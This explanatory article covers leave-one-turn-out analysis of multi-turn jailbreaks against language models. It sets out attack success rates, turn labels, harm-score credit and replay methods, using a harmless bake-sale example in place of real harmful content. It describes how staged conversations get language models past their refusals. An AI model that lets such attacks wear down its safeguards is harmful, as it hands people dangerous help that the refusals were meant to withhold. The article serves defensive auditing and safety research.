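# Leave-one-turn-out analysis of multi-turn jailbreaks: finding which messages an attack needed

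## Multi-turn jailbreaks and the question of which turns mattered

Companies that offer large language models as assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help committing a crime. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a harmful answer out of the model anyway. Early jailbreaks put everything into one message. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker sends several messages, sees the reply to each, and eventually gets the harmful answer. Most of the messages look ordinary on their own. Leave-one-turn-out analysis finds which parts of the conversation the attack needed. The analyst removes one earlier part from the recorded conversation, generates the last answer again, and checks whether it is still harmful.

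Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) count 45 distinct multi-turn attack methods in *SoK*, a survey whose literature search closed on 10 August 2026. They include a method only if it involves at least two messages and the model's replies to them, or coordinates several conversations towards one goal. This excludes a single message that contains an invented dialogue. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set of 10,389 multi-turn prompts covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. They found that some categories of request that appear benign in single-message tests become considerably more effective as attacks over several messages.

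*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested three models on the same harmful objective, presented once as a single query and once through a simulated conversation. All three gave far more harmful answers in the conversation, and models that had looked robust against the single query became substantially more compliant. The earlier messages apparently contributed to the harmful answers, but the comparison treats each conversation as a whole and doesn't separate the effects of individual messages.

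### The parties and the record they leave

The attacker may be a person, a fixed script or another language model. The target model is the model under attack, which much of the literature calls the victim. The judge is a model or classifier that scores how harmful a reply is, given the attacker's aim. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish the judge from the monitor, which is whatever safety mechanism a deployed system applies during a conversation. A researcher tells the judge the harmful aim explicitly, but a monitor has to infer it from the messages, and in some attacks it can do so only if it reads the whole session.

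A turn is one user message together with the target model's reply to it, and a trajectory is the full recorded sequence of turns in one dialogue. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, write $x_0$ for the harmful request behind the attack, $x_t$ for the user message at turn $t$ and $y_t$ for the reply. A trajectory of $T$ turns is then

$$\tau = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_T, y_T).$$

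The target model writes each reply $y_t$ with all the earlier turns in its context. The judge gives the reply a harm score $r(x_0, y_t)$ between 0 and 1, and the attack succeeds when the score reaches a threshold $\gamma$, which He and colleagues set at 0.9. Their dialogues stop when the attack succeeds or after a fixed maximum number of turns, usually five. In their data, therefore, only the last reply of a successful trajectory reaches the threshold.

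Researchers usually summarise many such dialogues with an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a reply that the judge counts as harmful. The rate depends on the judge, the number of turns the attacker may use and the number of attempts per request, so rates from different papers are seldom comparable without those details. Song and colleagues, for example, report separate rates for one, five and ten attempts.

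### Why a score for the whole dialogue is not enough

A harmless example is a conversation of five turns. In the first, a user mentions a bake sale at a primary school. The second is about where walnuts grow, the third about oven temperatures and the fourth about the price of honey. In the fifth, the user asks for a baklava recipe, and the assistant gives one with sunflower seeds instead of nuts. A judge that scores recipes for being nut-free gives this one a 1.

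Someone who has only the recipe and the score can't tell why the conversation ended as it did. The school may have been the reason, since many schools don't allow nuts. The talk of walnuts may have influenced the recipe. Or the assistant might have produced the same recipe without any earlier conversation.

The score $r(x_0, y_T)$ is computed from only the request and the last reply, so earlier turns affect it only through their effect on that reply. A final score of 1 therefore doesn't show which earlier turns the attack needed. In a five-turn attack, any subset of the four earlier turns could have been necessary, which leaves sixteen possibilities, including that none of them mattered.

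That last possibility is plausible for real attacks. According to He and colleagues, Yang and colleagues argued in *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (2025) that when a multi-turn attack makes its request directly, its advantage is often close to what an attacker would gain by repeating a single-message attempt. In controlled comparisons by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, however, success depended more on how deliberately the attack arranged its aim across turns than on matched increases in context length or in the number of queries. The two findings concern different attacks and need not conflict. Both are averages over many attacks, so they don't show what happened in any one recorded dialogue.

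Comparisons between whole attack methods have a similar problem. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn attack combines many decisions, so one method may have a higher success rate than another because of better messages, better control of the conversation or just a larger search budget. The benchmark addresses this by separating the components of a method, whereas leave-one-turn-out analysis separates the turns of a dialogue.

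An auditor wants that separation because a flagged conversation may be long, and the verdict "unsafe" doesn't show where to look. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) start from this problem in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, arguing that diagnosis requires locating the evidence in a conversation as well as classifying it as a whole. Mistakes about which turns mattered can do more harm when a defender trains a model on them. If the defender trains the model to be wary only of the last turn, it may let the earlier preparation through every time. If the defender treats every turn of a successful attack as dangerous, the model may learn to refuse ordinary questions, such as those about honey in the bake-sale example.

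### What looks dangerous, what did the harm, what the outcome needed

Three questions about a harmful dialogue are easy to confuse: which turn looks dangerous, which turn first produced harm, and which turn the outcome depended on. In the baklava conversation, where "nut-free" stands in for "harmful", a search for nut-related words finds the walnut question. The first nut-free recipe appears in the fifth turn. The outcome probably depended on the mention of the school, which contains no nut-related words.

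Subramanian and colleagues found that alarming vocabulary was a worse guide than chance to which parts of a conversation mattered. They tested a method called SurfaceRisk, which selects text by its suspicious wording, on 182 unsafe conversations in which two annotators had independently marked the evidence. SurfaceRisk selected text that both annotators had marked in 18.8% of cases, while random selection did so in 34.8%. The researchers also deleted the selected text from a separate set of conversations and reran Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Deleting SurfaceRisk's choices changed 7.2% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 17.7% for random deletions. Much of this material was written by language models instructed to produce particular styles of dialogue. Human attackers may be clumsier with their wording, so the gap could be narrower elsewhere.

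The question of where harm first appeared is about the replies. Under He and colleagues' stopping rule, the answer is trivial because the dialogue ends at the first reply over the threshold. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) address a harder version in *One Turn Too Late*. Their detector looks for the earliest turn at which delivering the reply would make the accumulated conversation sufficient to enable harmful action. The reply at that turn may itself score below the threshold, because several such replies can add up to something usable. A system that has to decide when to block a conversation needs to find this turn. However, the turn only marks where the harm appeared, and an earlier turn may have made it possible.

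The outcome depended on a turn if the conversation would have ended differently without it. Reading the original conversation can't settle this, so someone has to construct the version without that turn and see how it ends. In the example, this means removing the mention of the school, keeping the request for baklava, and checking whether the recipe now includes nuts.

Replacing the text closest to an unsafe reply does not always make the conversation much safer, as Subramanian and colleagues found when building their data. Their candidates were the user messages near the first unsafe reply and earlier ones that might have contributed. They replaced each candidate message or passage with neutral text, reran the conversation, and accepted the candidate as evidence only if the unsafe score fell by at least 0.25. Of 1,217 unsafe conversations, 638 contained a passage that passed this test. In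 the other 579, no single passage did, although the candidates included the text closest to the unsafe reply. Some of these 579 conversations may have had little harm to trace. In the held-out portion, both annotators confirmed an unsafe outcome for only 41.9% of them, compared with 84.2% of those with strong evidence. In others, the harm may have depended on several passages together, which replacing them one at a time can miss.

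### From deleted data points to deleted turns

The reasoning is much older than language models. The philosopher John Stuart Mill described a "method of difference": compare two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one, and if the effect occurs in one case and not in the other, the differing circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. In statistics the same idea became a routine check on data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, started from a complaint that carries over well to dialogue scores, namely that the overall summary figures of a regression can give a misleading picture of the data underneath. Cook's remedy was to delete one data point, fit the regression again and measure how far the estimates moved:

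$$D_i = \frac{(\hat\beta_{(-i)} - \hat\beta)^\top X^\top X\,(\hat\beta_{(-i)} - \hat\beta)}{p\,s^2}.$$

Here $\hat\beta$ contains the coefficients estimated from all the data, and $\hat\beta_{(-i)}$ contains those estimated without point $i$. The matrix $X$ contains the explanatory variables, $p$ is the number of coefficients, and $s^2$ is the estimated error variance. A large $D_i$ means that the result depends heavily on point $i$.

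One of Cook's examples shows that the point that fits a regression worst may not be the one whose deletion changes it most. The data, from an earlier study by Longley, relate American employment to six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 fits worst, with a studentized residual (the error divided by its standard error) of 1.83, but its $D_i$, which measures how much deleting that year changes the estimates, is only 0.23. The year 1951 has a smaller residual, 1.64, but the largest $D_i$ in the set, 0.61. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. An analyst who examined only the worst-fitting year would have missed the one that most affected the estimates, just as a search for suspicious words can miss an innocuous message that a jailbreak needed.

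In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) measured the importance of individual words to classifiers that predicted whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. They erased a word from the input and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood that the classifier assigned to the correct label. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the classifier did better without them. One was "bonehead" in a sentence that praised a film as "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The counterpart in a jailbreak would be a turn that made the attack less likely to succeed.

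The same paper also went beyond single words by searching for the smallest set of words whose removal would flip the decision. Sets are worth testing because even a very important input can have a substitute. In a related experiment, the researchers erased a component of the word representations that nearly all their tasks relied on, then retrained the models. Another component became dominant, and performance did not drop.

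*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) brings 26 removal-based techniques into one framework, which it ties explicitly to Mill. Each explanation is defined by three choices: how to remove a piece of the input, which behaviour of the model to watch, and how to turn the observed changes into a statement about each piece. For a jailbreak, each piece is a turn, the behaviour is the harmfulness of the final reply, and the simplest summary is the change in harmfulness after removing each turn by itself. Other summaries include the Shapley value, which averages a piece's effect over many combinations of the other pieces.

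In May 2026, He et al. applied one-at-a-time deletion to jailbreak dialogues and estimated that successful attacks needed slightly under half of their earlier turns. They present this result as an approximation, not a true measure of cause, and the differences from Cook's setting explain much of their caution. Deleting 1951 from a table doesn't change the figures for 1952, and Cook could calculate every $D_i$ from a single fit of the full data. In a dialogue, each deletion requires a new reply from the target model, and the remaining messages may answer or refer to deleted ones.

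## The leave-one-turn-out test, step by step

He and colleagues run the test on a finished dialogue, after the judge has scored its last reply. For a dialogue of $T$ turns, they go through the following steps once for each turn $t$ from 1 to $T-1$:

1. Take out turn $t$, both the user message $x_t$ and the reply $y_t$, and leave a short placeholder where it stood.
2. Keep the other earlier turns exactly as they were, including any replies that the target model wrote after turn $t$.
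3. Add the original final user message $x_T$ and have the target model answer it again. Call the new answer $y_T^{(-t)}$.
4. Have the judge score the new answer against the harmful request $x_0$, and compare the verdict with the original one.

Each pass starts from the full dialogue, so only one turn is missing at a time. A five-turn dialogue needs four new answers and four new scores.

In the bake-sale conversation, the first pass removes the message about the school and keeps the questions about walnuts, oven temperatures and honey, along with the assistant's original answers. The second pass restores the school message and removes the question about walnuts.

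### Why the target model answers again

The test is a form of leave-one-out attribution. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) apply this method to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt. They look for shortcuts because the direct method needs one evaluation per token. A dialogue has few enough turns to test each one directly.

Leave-one-out methods differ in what they measure. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses the probability of the response that the model has already given. For a question $Q$, a context $C$ made up of several sources, and a response $R$, the importance of source $s_i$ is

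$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

This requires no new response, but it could mislead for a jailbreak. Suppose that without a turn, the target model words its answer differently but the answer is just as harmful. The old wording has become much less probable, so the turn would look important even though the attack didn't need it. He and colleagues avoid this problem by generating a new answer and judging its content.

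Subramanian and colleagues use a baseline called LOTO, which has a similar name but doesn't generate new replies from the target model. It masks one user message at a time and has a classifier score the conversation again. This shows which messages the classifier relied on when it called the conversation unsafe, but the target model might have given the same harmful reply without them.

### Why the final turn stays

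The reply being judged answers the final user message, so without that message the target model has nothing to answer. An analyst could instead end the dialogue after turn $T-1$ and judge the reply there, but the final turn would then always count as necessary, because under He and colleagues' stopping rule $y_{T-1}$ scores below the threshold in every successful attack.

Keeping $x_T$ also means that the target model gets the same question in every pass, so any difference between the answers comes from either the earlier conversation or random variation.

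### The four labels

The original verdict and the new one can combine in four ways, and each combination has its own label:

| Original verdict | Verdict without turn $t$ | Label for turn $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (the attack succeeded) | Safe | Attack-critical |
| Harmful (the attack succeeded) | Harmful | Redundant |
| Safe (the attack failed) | Safe | Neutral |
| Safe (the attack failed) | Harmful | Safety-critical |

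The first two labels apply only to successful attacks and the last two only to failed ones. "Safe" means only that the score is below the threshold, so a reply that scores 0.85 counts as safe under He and colleagues' threshold of 0.9.

A safety-critical turn is one that kept a failed attack from succeeding. In a modified version of the bake-sale conversation, the user mentions in the second turn that they have a bag of walnuts to use up. The assistant puts walnuts in the baklava despite the school, so the "attack", whose aim is a nut-free recipe, fails. If removing the walnut turn makes the recipe nut-free, that turn was safety-critical. In real dialogues, a turn in which the target model refused may be safety-critical, because a refusal in the context may make another refusal more likely.

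### Turn credit

The labels use only the verdicts. Turn credit uses the scores behind them, and is the original harm score minus the score after removal:

$$c_t = r(x_0, y_T) - r\big(x_0, y_T^{(-t)}\big).$$

A large positive credit means the harm score fell a lot when the turn was removed. A credit near zero means the score barely changed, and a negative credit means it rose.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A five-turn attack ends with a reply that scores 0.96, and the threshold is 0.90. The analyst removes each of the first four turns separately and obtains these results:

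| Turn removed | New score | Credit | New verdict | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | Harmful | Redundant |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.66 | Safe | Attack-critical |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | Harmful | Redundant |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.11 | Safe | Attack-critical |

Turns 2 and 4 are both attack-critical, but turn 2 has six times the credit. Turns 3 and 4 have opposite labels, although their credits are only 0.08 apart. Changing the threshold can also change the labels, but it doesn't affect the credits. At a threshold of 0.80, only turn 2 would be attack-critical, and at 0.94, turns 2, 3 and 4 all would be.

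A little algebra shows how the two measures are related. A turn in a successful attack is critical when the new score is below $\gamma$, which is the same as saying that

$$c_t > r(x_0, y_T) - \gamma.$$

The right-hand side is the margin by which the original reply's score exceeded the threshold. In the example it is 0.06, so any turn with a credit above 0.06 is critical. If the original reply had scored 0.91, any credit above 0.01 would have been enough, so a turn with a credit of 0.05 would be critical there but redundant in the example. With a threshold of 0.9, the margin is at most 0.1 because scores can't exceed 1.

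Subramanian and colleagues use a much higher threshold, the same for every conversation. They treat a fall of at least 0.40 in the unsafe score as strong evidence and a fall of between 0.25 and 0.40 as weak evidence. For comparison, they also keep passages whose replacement moved the score by less than 0.15 in either direction. By these standards, turn 2 would be strong evidence, while turn 4, at 0.11, would count as little change.

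Their data suggest that when one passage matters, it often matters a lot. Of the 638 conversations in which they found a passage that passed their test, 632 had strong evidence and 6 had at best weak evidence. Borderline turns such as turn 4 may therefore be less common than the example implies. However, these counts don't show how many passages, like turn 4, caused falls of less than 0.25.

### What the score measures

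Turn credit looks like an amount of harm, but in He and colleagues' work it is a change in a classifier's output probability. Their judge is the HarmBench classifier, a language model fine-tuned to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a reply carries out a given harmful behaviour. It comes from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful test requests. He and colleagues derive the harm score from the probability that the classifier assigns to "Yes". Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, uses the same classifier and calculates

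$$p_{\text{harm}} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}.$$

A fall from 0.96 to 0.85 therefore means "Yes" has become somewhat less probable. It doesn't mean the answer is 11% less harmful or omits some of the harmful content. A brief harmful answer and a detailed one might both score 0.96, and a turn that led the target model to add the detail would then get zero credit.

Gao also compared the classifier's labels on 596 replies with the majority view of three human annotators. The classifier flagged 97.4% of the replies that the annotators considered harmful. But the annotators considered only 83.5% of the flagged replies harmful, so about one in six flags was a false alarm.

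If the judge wrongly marks the original reply as harmful, the analyst will look for critical turns in an attack that never succeeded. If it wrongly marks a new reply as harmful, a critical turn will appear redundant. Gao counted a reply as harmful whenever "Yes" was more probable than "No". The threshold of 0.9 in He et al. is stricter, so it should produce fewer false alarms but miss more harmful replies.

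### How often each label occurs

He and colleagues report the following shares of non-final turns:

| Attacks | Removal changed the verdict | Removal left the verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 47.1% (attack-critical) | 52.9% (redundant) |
| Failed | 5.9% (safety-critical) | 94.1% (neutral) |

Removing a turn changed the verdict in nearly half of the tests on successful attacks and in about one in seventeen of the tests on failed attacks.

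In the paper's standard set-up, a language model plays the attacker and the HarmBench classifier is the judge. The main targets are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, three fairly small models with public weights. The targets always choose the most probable next token, which limits random variation in their replies. The appendices describe this set-up at length, but they don't give the number of dialogues behind the four percentages or a breakdown by target model. Readers therefore can't calculate a margin of error or tell whether one model accounts for much of the result.

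The percentages are also shares of turns, so they don't show how critical turns are distributed across dialogues. Ten successful attacks of five turns each contain 40 non-final turns. If 19 of these are critical, the share is 47.5%, close to the published figure. Each dialogue could have about two critical turns, or five dialogues could have nearly all their earlier turns critical and the other five none. An auditor would want to know which, because in the second case half of the attacks would still have succeeded if any single earlier turn had been removed.

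Part of the gap between 47.1% and 5.9% probably comes from the position of the threshold, so the gap may overstate how much more single turns matter in attacks that succeed. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a fall of just over 0.1 is always enough to turn a success into a failure, but a failed attack whose last reply scored 0.10 needs a rise of 0.80 to become a success.

The attacker writes the final message after seeing the whole conversation, so the message may refer to the missing turn and make less sense without it. This can easily make a successful attack fail, but it is unlikely to make a failed one succeed. Some changed verdicts may also have little to do with the particular turn, because removing any text can disturb the target model's answer. A control replay can measure that effect.

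### What a critical label means

A critical label is a claim of the form "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). English negligence law has a similar "but for" test, under which a defendant is liable only if the damage would not have happened without the negligence.

A turn is attack-critical if, without it, the target model's answer to the final message of the recorded dialogue would have scored below the judge's threshold. A change to the dialogue, target model, final message, judge or threshold requires a new test.

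The choice of target model matters. He and colleagues had a separate safety classifier rate the user messages in successful attacks on each of their main targets. It rated the first message as safe in 87% of the attacks on gpt-oss-20b, but in only 56% of those on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because successful attacks on the two models begin so differently, a turn that was critical with one may well make no difference with the other.

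Keeping the final message unchanged is an equally important condition. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) also removes earlier messages while leaving the later ones unchanged, to test how much of the earlier history is still necessary once the later messages exist. This doesn't show whether the attacker could have come up with the later messages without the earlier conversation. In the bake-sale example, the user may have thought of baklava only because of the conversation about honey. The test removes the honey turn but keeps the request for baklava, so the honey turn will probably look redundant, even though the user might have asked for a different recipe without it.

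A critical turn is necessary under these conditions, but it may not be sufficient. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) explains the difference for text classifiers. To measure whether part of a text is sufficient, a researcher keeps only that part and checks whether the classifier's prediction stays the same. To measure whether it is necessary, the researcher removes that part and checks the prediction on the rest. Leave-one-turn-out analysis measures only necessity. In the worked example, the score fell to 0.30 without turn 2, but nobody tested the target model with only turn 2 and the final message. Turn 4 was also critical, so turn 2 would probably not have been enough.

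The label also doesn't show what anyone intended. The user who mentions a school bake sale may simply be planning one, even though the mention is critical. In a jailbreak, the attacker does have a harmful aim, but we know this from the original request $x_0$ and the conversation as a whole. An auditor who found the same critical message in an unknown user's conversation could not infer the same aim from it.

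The test covers one dialogue in which the jailbreak succeeded, so a critical label doesn't show that a message is dangerous in general. People may send the same message in thousands of harmless conversations. Calling a type of message risky also requires knowing how often it appears in ordinary conversations.

Similarly, a redundant label doesn't mean that the turn had no effect. Philosophers use the term preemption for cases where one cause produces an effect that a backup would have produced anyway. Doubts about such cases led David Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of his counterfactual theory of causation, according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A redundant turn may likewise have contributed to the harmful answer in the original dialogue, even though another turn could have taken its place.

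Finally, both labels apply to the whole turn. He and colleagues remove the user message and the target model's reply together, so a changed verdict doesn't show whether the final answer depended on the message or the reply. Subramanian and colleagues look for evidence only in the user's messages, and they acknowledge that this excludes cases in which earlier replies contributed to the harm.

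## What it means to remove a turn

In the formal definition given by He et al., removing a turn deletes it and joins the turns on either side. Their code instead replaces the turn with the notice "A round of dialogue is omitted here." Both versions leave out turn $t$, but the target model receives different text and may answer differently.

The target model wrote the later replies with turn $t$ in its context, so they may repeat what that turn contained. An analyst can keep those replies, have the target model write them again, or let the attacker continue the conversation with new messages. The same turn can be critical under one procedure and redundant under another.

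### What goes in the turn's place

In the bake-sale conversation, the user's first message mentions a sale at a primary school. An analyst could take the school out of the conversation in at least four ways:

| Edit | What the target model reads instead | Possible artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing; the conversation opens with the walnut question | Later messages may refer to something that is missing |
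| Masking | A notice that part of the conversation is missing | The model may react to the notice |
| Neutral replacement | A message with no relevant content, such as a greeting | The new message may have effects of its own |
| Minimal edit | The same message, with "office" instead of "primary school" | The new fact may have effects of its own |

Deleting a turn can leave later messages referring to something that is no longer in the conversation. Suppose the user's last message asked for "a recipe for the sale I mentioned". Without the first turn, the assistant might ask which sale the user means. That reply wouldn't count as a nut-free recipe, so the first turn would look critical. It would look just as critical if the sale had been at an office, because the last message needed some sale to refer to.

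Deletion also changes the layout of the conversation. Removing a whole turn keeps the user and assistant messages alternating, but removing only a reply leaves two user messages in a row. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about videos, with the user giving the clues one message at a time. When they deleted the model's earlier replies and generated the last answer again, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points across six models. Deletion also moves all the later text to an earlier position in the model's input, which might have affected the answers, so they reran the five models with public weights, leaving out the replies but keeping the position numbers of the remaining text. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 12.6 points, so the change of position alone can't explain the gains.

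A masking notice explains the gap to the model, but ordinary conversations rarely contain such notices, and a cautious model might respond more cautiously when told that something is missing. He et al. warn more generally that masking a turn while keeping the final message may cause a distribution shift, meaning the input no longer resembles what the model normally receives. If the notice makes the target model more likely to refuse, some of the turns they count as attack-critical had no effect on the outcome.

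A neutral replacement preserves the number of turns and the alternation between speakers, but it is still a message and can affect the model's response. Suresh and colleagues also tried replacing every earlier reply with the word "Noted." This helped four of the six models. For a fifth, Kimi-VL-A3B, accuracy fell from 20.8% to 7.9%, although deleting the same replies had raised it to 27.1%. Both edits removed the same content, so its loss can't explain the opposite results. Someone who tried only the "Noted." version would have wrongly concluded that this model depended heavily on its earlier replies. The effect would probably be smaller in a leave-one-turn-out test, which replaces only one turn.

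Some details of the edit seem to matter much less. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced earlier replies in ordinary tasks, such as coding and arithmetic, with the word "Acknowledged." One version used the word once per reply, and another repeated it to match the original reply's word count. On the same 264 conversations, the short version raised the average score by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068, on a scale from 0 to 1. Subramanian and colleagues compared deleting suspect words with overwriting them with spaces. Deletion changed 48.4% of their own classifier's "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", and overwriting changed 50.0%. However, the classifier only had to read a fixed conversation, and a model that has to write a reply could be more sensitive to odd gaps.

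A minimal edit avoids most of these artefacts because the message keeps its length, grammar and place in the conversation. It also supports a more precise conclusion. If changing "primary school" to "office" puts the walnuts back in the baklava, the school mattered and the rest of the message was incidental.

A minimal edit has the drawback of adding information as well as removing it. A cautious assistant might leave nuts out of the baklava if no message mentions the sale, because it can't tell who will eat it, but use them if a message says the sale is at an office, where the eaters would be adults. The school message would then be redundant according to the deletion test and critical according to the minimal edit. Both results would be correct, because "without the school" can mean either that nobody mentioned where the sale was or that it was somewhere else.

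### Which replies to write again

Because He and colleagues regenerate only the final reply, the removed content can survive in replies that the target model wrote after reading it.

In two studies, a model's earlier replies influenced its later answers, whatever had originally led to those replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that when models read their own past replies, reasoning errors, invented facts and stylistic quirks could spread from one turn to the next. Suresh and colleagues planted a wrong guess among the model's earlier replies, and accuracy on the last answer fell by 2.2 to 28.9 points, depending on the model.

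A replay removes this residue. The analyst edits turn $t$, then resends the remaining user messages in their original order, and the target model writes a new reply to each. Li and colleagues use replay in a procedure called Turn Surgery, which replaces one earlier reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of the 237 conversations they selected, at least one replacement improved the final score. Averaged over conversations, 57.6% of the replacements left the final score unchanged and 10.8% made it worse.

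Replay also introduces an artefact, because the user messages were written in response to the original replies and stay the same when the replies are regenerated. A user may thank the assistant for a tip it never gave, or object to a refusal that didn't happen in the replay. The mismatch usually grows with the number of turns after the edit.

The remaining option is to let the attacker respond to the new replies too. Everything after turn $t$ can then change, including the final message. *MACIE* (2025) takes a closely related approach to multi-agent systems. It overrides one agent's action and lets the other agents and the environment respond naturally, although it simulates their responses with a learned causal model. For jailbreaks, this procedure requires access to the attacker, which an auditor with only a log of an unknown user's conversation doesn't have.

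Removing a turn also requires a rule about what the attacker may do next. An attacker who notices the change might simply send the missing content one turn later. *Thought Branches* (2025) deals with the same difficulty in the written reasoning of language models, where a model may repeat a step that the researchers have just removed. The paper counts the resamples needed before the content stays out, then measures the effect of its full absence. In a dialogue, letting the content return tests whether the attacker can recover from losing the turn, while keeping it out tests whether any attack can succeed without that content, which is a much stronger condition.

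### A dialogue in which the methods disagree

With a small change to the bake-sale conversation, the three procedures give different results. The user again mentions the school in the first turn and asks about walnuts in the second. This time the assistant says where walnuts grow and adds that it's best to keep nuts out of anything for the sale, since many schools don't allow them. The user then asks about oven temperatures and honey, and finally requests baklava. The assistant responds with the recipe that uses sunflower seeds. The judge scores recipes for being nut-free, with a threshold of 0.9.

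If the analyst removes the first turn, which mentions the school, and regenerates only the final reply, the second turn still contains the assistant's warning about nuts and schools. The new recipe is then also nut-free, so the school message is redundant.

In a replay without the school message, the assistant answers the walnut question by naming only a few countries. Nothing in the conversation now discourages nuts, so the baklava contains walnuts, which makes the school message critical.

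If the user is also free to adapt, they may notice that the assistant is treating this as ordinary home baking and mention the school in the third turn. The recipe is nut-free again, and the original school message is redundant. With invented scores, the results look like this:

| What changes after the first turn | New score | Fall from 0.96 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final reply | 0.94 | 0.02 | Redundant |
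| Every later reply | 0.10 | 0.86 | Critical |
| Every later reply and user message | 0.95 | 0.01 | Redundant |

Regenerating only the final reply can also overstate a turn's importance. Suppose the assistant had warned about nuts in its first reply, and the user's third message asked about biscuits "for the children's stall". The assistant gave only a temperature in its third reply because it had already covered nuts. If the analyst removes the first turn and keeps that third reply, the warning is gone and the baklava may contain walnuts. In a replay, the assistant hasn't yet warned about nuts when it reads about the children's stall, and may well do so then. The first turn would then appear critical when only the final reply is regenerated, but redundant in the replay.

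Replay could therefore give a higher or lower share of attack-critical turns than the 47.1% that He and colleagues report. Subramanian and colleagues do use replay, but we can't tell from their results which it would be, because they tested only selected messages, from different dialogues and on different target models.

### Direct and total effects

Causal inference calls these differences total and direct effects. A total effect is the whole change in an outcome when a cause changes and everything downstream responds. A direct effect is the change that remains when the steps in between stay the same. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates them with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself influence the disease or alter how well the drug works. The drug's total effect includes whatever the extra aspirin does, while its direct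 effect is the difference between treatment and no treatment at the same aspirin intake.

"The same aspirin intake" is still ambiguous. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out that the three standard concepts of direct effect differ in what it means for the intermediate variable to stay unchanged. Pearl distinguishes two versions. For a controlled direct effect, the researcher sets everyone's aspirin intake to one chosen level. For a natural direct effect, each patient keeps the level they would have taken in the comparison condition.

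Write $Y$ for the outcome, $x^*$ for the comparison condition, $x$ for the changed condition and $Z$ for the intermediate steps. The natural direct effect for one case is

$$Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*},$$

where $Z_{x^*}$ is the value that the intermediate steps take under $x^*$. In a dialogue, $x^*$ is the conversation with turn $t$, $x$ is the conversation without it, $Z$ is everything between turn $t$ and the final reply, and $Y$ is the harm score. Keeping the recorded later turns sets $Z$ to $Z_{x^*}$. The turn credit of He and colleagues is therefore a natural direct effect with the sign reversed, so that a fall in harm counts as positive.

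This quantity is hard to measure in patients because, as Pearl notes, it would require testing the same people both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. It is much easier to measure in a dialogue because the log already contains $Z_{x^*}$, and the target model can answer the edited conversation without remembering the original.

Letting both the attacker and the target model respond to the removal of a turn gives its total effect. Replay falls between the direct and total effects because the removal can change the target model's later replies but not the attacker's later messages. Li and colleagues likewise state that their results exclude any effect that works by changing what the user says next.

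If $r_0$ is the original score and the other three scores come from the three procedures, the total fall splits into parts:

$$r_0 - r_{\text{free}} = (r_0 - r_{\text{final}}) + (r_{\text{final}} - r_{\text{replay}}) + (r_{\text{replay}} - r_{\text{free}}).$$

The parts are the direct effect (0.02 in the baklava example), the additional effect through later replies (0.84), and the additional effect through later user messages (−0.85), which add up to 0.01. The school message had a large effect through the assistant's warning, but a user who was free to adapt could make up for nearly all of it.

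This split depends on the order in which the analyst makes the changes. The 0.84 is the effect of the later replies in a conversation without the school message. With the message still present, rewriting those replies might make no difference, because the assistant could work out the nut problem from the message alone. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence for agents that may read malicious instructions hidden in other material, shows how to measure the effect both with and without the message. It runs up to four versions of a step, combining original or masked user input with original or cleaned intermediate content that has been stored. The same design for a jailbreak dialogue would combine the original turn or its replacement with the later replies from either the original conversation or the replay.

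Which effect to measure depends on the decision an analyst has to make. An analyst who wants to know which parts of a finished conversation the last reply relied on needs the direct effect. Replay is better for estimating what would have happened if a filter had replaced one message in a scripted attack. If the attacker would have noticed the filter and tried something else, the analyst needs the total effect. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) gives some reason to expect these effects to differ in practice. It deletes one document from a search agent's results and lets the agent continue. Its main finding is that a document's static usefulness doesn't predict its causal usefulness over the whole search.

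### How MTAG-Bench turns replays into labels

Subramanian and colleagues used replay to label MTAG-Bench, a dataset of 4,167 conversations for training and testing models that locate evidence in unsafe dialogues. They made the unsafe conversations in two ways. In one part, a language model wrote each user message after seeing the target model's previous reply. In the other, a language model wrote all the user messages in advance, and the researchers then ran them against the target model. For the second kind, the labelling works roughly as follows:

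1. A judge finds the earliest reply with an unsafe score of at least 0.50, and with a confidence of at least 0.55 in that verdict.
2. The researchers select up to four user messages from around that reply and from earlier in the conversation. Within these, they choose up to six passages that might have contributed to the harm and two background passages as negative controls.
3. They replay the conversation with no changes. If the result differs from the stored conversation in any way, they discard the trial.
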